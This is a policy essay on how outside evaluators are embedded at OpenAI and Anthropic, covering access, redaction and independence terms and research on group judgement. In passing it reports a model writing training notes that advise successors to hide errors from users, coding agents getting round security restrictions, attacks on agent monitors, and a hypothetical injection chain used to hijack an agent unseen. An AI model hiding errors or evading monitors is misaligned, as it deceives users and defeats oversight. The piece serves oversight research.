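Outsiders were working inside both companies before the promises. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic began in August. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI, attacking the system that monitors its AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

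OpenAI's earlier terms were also restrictive. When METR evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. The September promises offered evaluators much more independence. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*.

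On 18 September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about what those promises should mean, and the number later passed 200. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff and a direct line to the company's board. They also want evaluators to do no other significant business with the developer and to take no payment that depends on their findings. In addition, they want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after they report unfavorable findings.

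Under these conditions evaluators would have full editorial control, but the developer could still remove passages to protect intellectual property, privacy, security, public safety or customer information. The exception for intellectual property is broad. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. A record of how much a new training method speeds up research, for example, would be both. The letter would therefore permit many of the cuts that worry evaluators, although it would limit how long redactions could take.

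The signatories want such conditions standardised and enforced. They cite AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example, and list METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among its early uses. Several signatories work for evaluators that stood to gain from better terms, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. They also know first-hand how restrictions affect the work.

The White House accord of 29 September was much less demanding. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could arguably honour it by hiring one contractor to look at one safeguard.

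Meanwhile, the companies were negotiating with evaluators in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

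Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks. The agreements that followed fit both accounts fairly well, since Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept one over reports from newer partners.

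### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

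OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. In the statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

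The public evidence isn't enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI gave no details of the violations, and it may not have been able to without repeating the sensitive information. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because an employee whose job is to brief outsiders can break a confidentiality rule while doing it.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how much they can safely say to METR. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He is a party to the dispute and was passing on what others had told him, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear was. A written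 rule about what staff may tell evaluators would help regardless of which side is right.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the worst of this did not happen.

### What the evaluators may do

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR and its plans for other evaluators in a post on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

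| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date reported |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, whether models behave as intended | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors | Not reported |
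| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate | Further stage planned for 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not reported |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and Faculty is the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

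The two arrangements with the most published detail are METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. Each involves six people, but their terms differ considerably.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names |
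| Internal messages | Not specified in press reports | No access to Slack, according to a critic |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Not reported |
| Other ties | Free use of models | Earlier joint research |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| Attestation | No requirement reported | Required for some information from employees |
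| Cooling-off period | None reported | None reported |

A cooling-off period temporarily bars someone who leaves an evaluator from taking a job with a company she evaluated, or the reverse. It keeps the prospect of a job from influencing a report. The ban that Reuters described, on working inside two laboratories at once, would instead protect a developer's secrets from a rival.

Anthropic has put its evaluators into three tiers. According to Reuters, those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only the top tier has employee-like access, and METR is its only member so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

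Press reports differ on whether Anthropic withholds some information from METR or can only remove it from METR's reports. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's design) are off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, says Anthropic can remove these three categories from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, an evaluator who couldn't see the design might never notice, while one who could see it but not publish it could still warn that monitoring had become less reliable.

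At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within a single training run and the access both sides have agreed on. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The parties had only preliminarily agreed on the test of OpenAI's monitors, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that they were still discussing its scope.

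### Unfavourable findings and employees' statements

Accounts of the Apollo agreement give different impressions of whether OpenAI can hide bad news. Mother Jones lists only the grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information: technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the list agrees with other reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable to the company. Apollo's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, applies a similar limit to redactions from Apollo's published reports.

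OpenAI therefore can't cite embarrassment as a reason to withhold a record. It can still withhold an embarrassing record that also contains a trade secret, and records of how OpenAI trains its best models probably often contain one. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. This improves on the summer's work at OpenAI, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

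An attestation rule also bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training task rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can look for this pattern in the training records and publish any evidence it finds. If OpenAI has withheld those records to protect intellectual property, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, readers will learn that Apollo asked for an attestation and didn't get one, but they may not learn what the engineer described.

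There is a reasonable case for the rule, because an engineer can be mistaken or describe a plan that the company later dropped, and a formal statement gives the public something to hold OpenAI to. But the rule works best when Apollo can check most claims for itself, so its value depends on how much information OpenAI withholds.

The restrictions on contacts make this harder. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about her managers is unlikely to accept that, especially so soon after the dismissals. OpenAI told NPR, whose report WXPR carried, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom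 to ask, but not an employee who wants to raise something in confidence.

### What the evaluators have published

METR published the first reports from this period, reviewing the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and the automated research section on 5 November (both reviews are in METR's list of updates). Its study of research acceleration followed, and the heavy redactions in it show that a company that has given up its veto can still do a lot to limit what the public learns.

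Apollo has promised two reports, one on whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, and the other on evaluations, internal use, and whether such subversion would be detectable. According to UA.News, Apollo did not announce a start date. Even if the team began on the day OpenAI announced the agreement, its four months would run into March 2027, so the first real test of OpenAI's redaction terms is still to come.

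### The case for working inside

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that some risks depend on what happens inside a company. Testing a finished model through an ordinary interface doesn't reveal which permissions the developer gives its own AI agents, who reads the alerts from its monitors, or what staff did when an earlier version misbehaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, makes this argument and adds that embedded evaluators can get deeper access under stronger security controls.

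Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A small nonprofit would be an attractive target if it stored several developers' training records, and less attractive if its staff read them on the developers' own devices.

Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* includes a proposal for third parties to assess whole training runs, on the grounds that tests of the final model will be insufficient to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Evaluators would examine intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards it trained on, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A finished model that has learned to recognise tests may behave well in all of them, but earlier versions may show how that behaviour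 developed.

OpenAI has published an example of the evidence that training can contain. According to UA.News, GPT‑5.6 Sol began writing notes during its training that advised its successors to hide errors from users. Someone who saw only the finished model might never have learned of those notes. OpenAI found them without outside help, so the example supports examining training more than it supports having outsiders do it. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, which gives it an interest in other people thinking them necessary.

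Inside access can also help with a problem that affects every test of an AI model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results about anything beyond the specific settings of the test. One of the four claims Apollo will examine is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use at OpenAI. Evaluators can check that claim more directly with records of real work than with an invented scenario.

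GovAI examines seven design questions about embedded assessments: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. On scope, it recommends that companies start with at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's agreements clearly cover alignment and, if the parties settle the details, monitoring. None of the four announced subjects is explicitly about agents' permissions. Leaving these out seems strange, because only that summer METR and Redwood had identified a way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions.

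GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet that pace while the project lasts, but nothing obliges OpenAI to renew it. Continuous assessment also prevents a company from delaying a risky training run until the evaluators leave. But evaluators who stay for years will get to know the staff well and may come to share their assumptions.

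Embedded evaluators need a way to escalate findings that can't wait for a report, such as an agent trying to disable its monitor. They need to know in advance whom to call and what to do if that person disagrees. GovAI recommends clear mechanisms for this, and the open letter's demand for direct contact with company boards would provide one.

The proposals by GovAI and the AI Evaluator Forum agree on much, but they are not independent, because at least two of the eight people who wrote the GovAI paper, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the letter.

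### Objections and the companies' replies

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object that it does not provide the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees "help you find your blind spots". Reading the messages could also help, because staff who disagree about a risk often say so in writing before anyone prepares an official answer.

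OpenAI replied, according to WXPR, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for evaluating key safety claims. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible for the work.

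Both descriptions can be accurate. Deep access to one training run is valuable, and the largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible choice. But it is less access than an employee has, who can follow a problem from one project to the next. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but notes that OpenAI tied the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI could answer this objection by publishing a date or a condition for the next increase in access.

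Some people doubt that METR's arrangement at Anthropic is big enough either. Anthropic compared it to stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He says six people will spend most of their capacity keeping up. Krell has no special knowledge of Anthropic, but the problem is real. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to leave most of their reading to an AI model. Six people can do useful work if they choose a few questions well, but a finding that nothing was wrong would then cover only those questions.

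Commercial ties are a stronger objection to some evaluators than to others. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. He takes the refusal as evidence of good motives, which is fair, but a company that has attracted one such offer may hope for a better one. Goodfire's findings will also go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It is reasonable for OpenAI to buy such work, as long as nobody counts it as an independent check.

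Faculty raises a similar question because Accenture owns it. The signatories of the open letter would exclude any evaluator that does other significant business with the developer. Whether that would rule out Faculty depends on what else Accenture does for Anthropic, and a published list of the two companies' dealings would let readers judge. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of the evaluation of that company, but a rule for individuals can't deal with the interests of the organisation as a whole.

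An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on a developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The new agreements may add to this pressure. Apollo calls its pilot a first step toward broader access, so it has something to gain from OpenAI's goodwill. SecureBio is examining Anthropic's work, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review.

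Anthropic starts new evaluators in a lower tier to give them time to learn how its models operate and to establish a working relationship. This is sensible, since a badly informed report could mislead the public and wouldn't help the evaluator either. But Anthropic could set the conditions for promotion in advance, or let an outside body decide when an evaluator has met them. Either would give SecureBio less reason to worry that a critical report might hurt its chances of promotion.

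The companies fear that evaluators who move between laboratories will take secrets to a competitor. Outside critics may be more concerned that an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year will soften a report. A ban on working inside two laboratories at once would ease the companies' fear but not the critics' concern. It could also remove the people best placed to notice a weakness that two developers share, such as a fault in the same outsourced test environment. Cooling-off periods would address the critics' concern more directly, but few people have the skills for this work, and some might refuse a job that closed off their next one.

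Donations let evaluators avoid depending on developers' fees. Because METR has donors, it doesn't need Anthropic's money to publish a critical report, which is a good answer to the charge that a developer has bought its evaluator. But if the same few donors pay for several evaluators and for the people who write the standards, those groups may agree because they share a donor's view of which risks matter. The evaluators could then all look for the same kinds of danger, even if they are completely honest.

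### Terms that protect judgement

Most of the terms in dispute protect organisational independence. A ban on vetoes, narrow redactions, payment that doesn't depend on results and protection from retaliation make it easier for an evaluator to report what it finds, but they have little effect on where it looks for problems.

Access can increase or reduce evaluators' independence of judgement. METR's staff at Anthropic can search internal systems themselves, so they don't have to rely on documents the company selected. They also work alongside Anthropic's own risk assessors, on similar equipment, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. After some months, a METR employee might think of the same questions as the risk assessors and stop thinking of others. Limited contact, as at OpenAI, would reduce this influence, but the approved contacts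 may be the people who hold the company's official view.

The wording of the task also affects what evaluators look for. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims for Apollo to test, all of which would be good news if true. The first, that training did not incentivise subversion, is precise enough that one clear counterexample would refute it. But an evaluator with four months to settle four claims has little time to look for dangers that none of them mentions. METR has more room to find unexpected problems because its task is to find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

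One condition in the open letter directly addresses evaluators' judgement. The signatories want companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. METR has already published such a disagreement from its work at Anthropic, reporting that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic thought they had not.

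OpenAI has met the first half of this condition by choosing four evaluators, but it has given them largely separate subjects, which involves a trade-off. Suppose there are four equally large areas of risk, OpenAI misses 30% of the flaws in each, and every evaluator independently misses half. With one evaluator in each area, OpenAI and the evaluators together miss 15% of all flaws. With two evaluators in each of two areas, they miss 7.5% in those areas but 30% in the others, or about 19% overall, so spreading the evaluators out finds more flaws.

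If each evaluator studies a different subject, nobody checks the evaluators' work. If only Transluce studies OpenAI's alignment tests and it overlooks a gap, no other outsider has seen the evidence needed to disagree. Evaluators can disagree informatively in public only where their subjects overlap. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour that arises in training, so OpenAI could ask them to examine the same part of a training run. If they worked separately and recorded their findings before comparing them, the overlap between those findings would also give a rough estimate of how much both had missed.

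## Experiments on groups that judge together

It makes sense for evaluators to record their findings before comparing them if discussion changes what people think or are willing to say. Psychologists and software engineers have tested whether discussion does this. Most of their subjects were students who chose between imaginary candidates, listed ideas or looked for errors in documents, so some results apply better than others to joint AI tests.

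### How much of groupthink survives testing

Janis thought groupthink was most likely in a cohesive group that was cut off from outside experts, had no methodical way to make decisions, and had a leader who promoted a preferred answer. He later added three more causes: like-minded members, stress from outside threats, and low self-esteem. In his theory, these causes together produce eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters, and believe that everyone agrees. Some act as "mindguards" and shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers few alternatives and overlooks the risks of the one it prefers.

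As Esser (1998) explains in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis built his theory of groupthink by comparing four American policy disasters, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up. Janis knew how each case had ended, and it is easy to find overconfidence and silence in the records of a plan known to have failed. Two successes are too few to show whether the same signs are also common before plans succeed.

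Later researchers made the case studies more systematic. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored how closely ten decisions matched a description of an ideal case of groupthink, and Clark McCauley re-examined eight. Esser compares their results with those of 11 laboratory studies.

| Proposed cause | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak or no link | Mostly weak, mixed or no effect |
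| Leader who promotes an answer | Among the best predictors | Fairly consistent support |
| No methodical procedure | Strong link when combined with other faults of organisation | Support in three of four studies |
| Insulation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, mixed results |
| Like-minded members | Among the best predictors | Too few studies |
| Stress and low self-esteem | Weak link | Too few studies |

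Cohesion was central to Janis's theory, but it predicts little by itself. All eight decisions McCauley examined came from cohesive groups, but he classed only six as groupthink. An analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Several experiments found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with someone they trust.

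The laboratory groups may also not have been truly cohesive. Some experimenters tried to create cohesion by telling strangers that their personalities were compatible. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues instead gave groups a shared label and threatened members' self-esteem. According to Esser, the threat was that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat.

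The evidence about leaders is better. In Carrie Leana's experiment, groups whose leaders pushed a solution discussed fewer alternatives and tended to accept the leader's choice, although their members agreed with it less in private. McCauley likewise concluded that in two of his six groupthink cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, people had gone along with a decision they didn't believe in, while in the other four they had come to believe in it. In a joint test, a private written record would expose the first kind of agreement, but it could guard against the second only if people wrote it before the meeting.

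Methodical procedures may help protect groups from groupthink. The jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean had five of Janis's seven causes of groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers who studied the jury attributed this mostly to its methodical way of working, though a single jury can't show that this was the reason.

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, are harsher about the theory as a whole. They counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Few of the experiments produced the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause, and none supported the full chain from causes to symptoms to bad decisions. They also disagree with Esser's review about a 1984 study by Callaway and Esser, which they count as showing no harm to decisions. Esser reports that the first analysis found nothing,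 but that cohesive groups without good procedures did worse once the researchers regrouped the data by how cohesive members said they felt. That result deserves less weight because it appeared only on a second analysis, particularly since Esser was reviewing his own study. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

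Janis's groups also differ from a joint test. They usually had one leader and had to settle on one plan, while a developer and an outside evaluator have different employers and can publish different conclusions. A joint test most resembles Janis's groups when the two teams meet to agree on how serious a finding is. On this evidence, friendly relations between the teams are a poor reason to suspect the result, and a better reason is that the developer's head of safety opened the meeting by announcing that the safeguards held up well.

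### What everyone knows and what one person knows

The developer's staff and the outside evaluators usually know different things, which is a major reason to bring them together. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups use such differences. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each.

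When every member had read everything, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. In the other 38 groups, each of the four members had read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. Each member got a different two, so the group together still had all the information. Only 7 of these groups (18%) chose A, even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

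Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions people arrived with. In one of the two versions with divided information, support for candidate B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Of the 47 groups across the whole experiment that began with one candidate ahead, 43 chose that candidate.

Stasser and Titus argue that group discussion can miss facts known to only one member because people argue for the option they already prefer, and because a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Nobody has to hold anything back for this to happen, so it is a different problem from groupthink.

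The result has held up well. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which combined 65 such studies. The share of unique information that a group brought out correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, and the proportion of discussion spent on unique information correlated at 0.25. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which cites the same meta-analysis, reports that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The correlations don't prove that pooling information caused better decisions, since more capable groups may both pool more and decide better. But Stasser and Titus assigned information at random, so its distribution affected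 decisions in their experiment.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing what everyone already knew, but only the amount of unique information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

People are even less likely to find the best answer when they hear others' conclusions first. Nicholson and colleagues describe a study in which Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave some people invented reports of what their fellow group members preferred. Of these people, 28% found the best answer, compared with 61% of those who saw no preferences. When people met face to face, groups told to exchange facts before preferences succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that exchanged preferences first.

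METR was in a similar position to the less successful groups when it read the internal review of Anthropic's sabotage report before finishing its own review. A developer can give an evaluator the same logs and test results without sharing its conclusions.

Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of all groups would get such a problem wrong even if they exchanged all their information, because people give more weight to evidence that fits the view they already hold. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the worse option even though members had the same goals and a financial incentive to choose well.

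In these experiments, knowledge was divided among the group, as it is in a joint test, but the researchers deliberately gave each person a misleading share. In a real test, what only one person knows will often support the same conclusion as what everyone knows, and overlooking it then does little harm. Testers can also collect more evidence, which the students couldn't. If an engineer says an attack works, the others can try it. Stasser and Titus limited their explanation to questions without a provable answer. Such questions usually include whether an attack is serious enough to delay a release, but not whether it works.

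### Producing ideas and making estimates

Joint testers also meet to decide what to try. Brainstorming research suggests that they would come up with more ideas if they first worked alone. In 1987 the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared groups talking with the same number of people working separately, whose ideas the researchers then combined. The people working separately produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. There was no difference in the other four, all of which used pairs.

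Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas into a microphone. Some could speak whenever they liked, while others had to wait until nobody else was speaking. Having to wait cut the number of ideas by roughly half or more, even for people who couldn't hear the others. Fear of criticism and reduced effort explained much less.

This problem is easy to fix, since people who write their ideas down don't have to take turns. It affects the planning meetings for a joint test more than the testing itself, when each person usually works at a separate computer. The experiments also counted ideas for problems that anyone could discuss. An outside evaluator who doesn't know how a safeguard works may list many attacks that have no chance of succeeding, and ten minutes with the engineer who built it could help more than the lost ideas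 would have.

When people make estimates together, they risk copying one another. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and had them answer each one five times. Between answers, some saw the other participants' estimates or the average, and others saw nothing. Those who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

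Seeing other answers doesn't always have this effect. In a larger 2017 experiment, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola arranged people in networks. Group estimates improved when everyone had the same number of contacts. When one person was at the centre, the others moved towards that person's estimate, so the group's accuracy depended on how good that estimate was. The developer's lead researcher may be in a similar position in a joint test, because everyone asks her how to interpret the data.

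The same concern applies to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research has sped up. If METR and Anthropic had each written down an estimate in August, before the work began, readers could see how far each had moved from it. A change in METR's view might still reflect good evidence, which the Zurich students never received.

### Programs and inspection meetings

Programs written by people had earlier shown shared failures like those Ron and colleagues found among coding agents. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two American universities had each written separately from the same specification. The programs decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Most were very reliable, and six never failed in a million random tests. But on 1,255 of the test inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs'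 individual failure rates would have predicted about 126 such inputs. In some cases, eight programs failed on the same input.

Differences in difficulty can explain this even if the programmers had no contact with each other. But the students had to write a whole program, while testers can choose where to look, so evaluators who work separately have more room to differ than the students did.

Software inspections resemble a joint test more closely, because several people search for defects in the same material and then compare notes. In 1993 Lawrence Votta examined inspections at AT&T and found that inspectors discovered only about 4% of the defects in meetings and the rest while preparing individually. Companies had assumed for years that much of the searching happened in the meetings.

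Meetings can lose defects too. Adam Porter, Votta and Victor Basili had 48 graduate students inspect software requirements in 16 teams of three. The meetings turned up some new defects, but the teams failed to record about as many that a member had already found. For example, if three testers arrive with 20 different flaws, find one more together and wrongly dismiss one of the original 20, the final list still contains 20. Its readers wouldn't know that a flaw was missing unless the testers kept their original notes.

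In 1998, Philip Johnson and Danu Tjahjono compared meeting with working separately, using 24 groups of three. The groups that met took more time and did not find significantly more defects. But they were better at eliminating false reports, and the participants preferred meeting.

These experiments are some of the best evidence available on joint testing, because the task was to find flaws and the researchers could count them. The results support searching separately and then meeting to check what was found. However, the inspectors all read much the same document. An outside evaluator and a developer's engineer have different information, so talking to each other may give them leads that two inspectors reading the same pages could not get.

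### When talking helps

False alarms are a serious problem in AI testing. The auditors in the UK AISI game thought that all three benign models were probably hiding their abilities. In a real joint test, the developer might explain straight away that a suspicious refusal comes from a filter and not from the model. The evaluator could then check the filter's logs and move on. But if nobody checks, a plausible explanation could also lead the evaluator to dismiss a real flaw.

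People who judge together can also combine pieces of evidence that seem minor separately. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect who all know the same two incriminating facts. Each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. If they vote separately, all three say "guilty". If they share what they know, they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

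The same can happen when people test an AI agent. Suppose three testers all know that the agent's filter blocks the standard attacks and that its monitor caught last month's test. One has also noticed that the filter doesn't read uploaded files, another that the agent follows instructions it finds in those files, and the third that the monitor doesn't record what the agent does with them. Each tester alone would call the system fairly safe, but combining their observations reveals a way to take control of the agent without anyone noticing. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent similarly combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the AI.

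This kind of pooling may work better among people who know one another. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a crime to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When each person had clues nobody else had seen, groups of three acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did best. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the people who knew one another exchanged information.

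This result favours embedding evaluators, since a METR employee who has worked alongside Anthropic's staff for a month may hear things that nobody would tell a visitor. But the students had no company secrets or reputation to protect, so familiarity may help less when some of the information is embarrassing.

Differences in ability also affect whether discussion helps. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes perceptual tasks in which pairs with similar ability gained from deciding together, while unequal pairs did worse than their better member would have done alone. In a joint test, the developer's engineer may know far more about the monitor, while the outside evaluator may know far more about attacking it. Giving both an equal say on every question would waste some of that knowledge, but so would letting the developer decide every question.

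### Real and assigned dissent

One remedy for groups that agree too easily is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a proposal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocates led to better decisions than simply accepting an expert's recommendation. That comparison fits joint tests fairly well, because outside evaluators often start with the developer's expert view of its own system.

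In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a person who really disagreed with the group with three kinds of assigned devil's advocate. None of the three stimulated the others' thinking as well as the real dissenter did. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it.

Nicholson and colleagues report other mixed results. In one experiment, devil's advocacy improved decisions but also led to more personal friction. That friction would be a problem for evaluators who depend on the developer's goodwill for access. In another, each member of a three-person group had to argue for a different candidate. The groups brought out more of the information that only one member knew, but their decisions were no better. People who have to win an argument may use new facts to support their position instead of reconsidering it.

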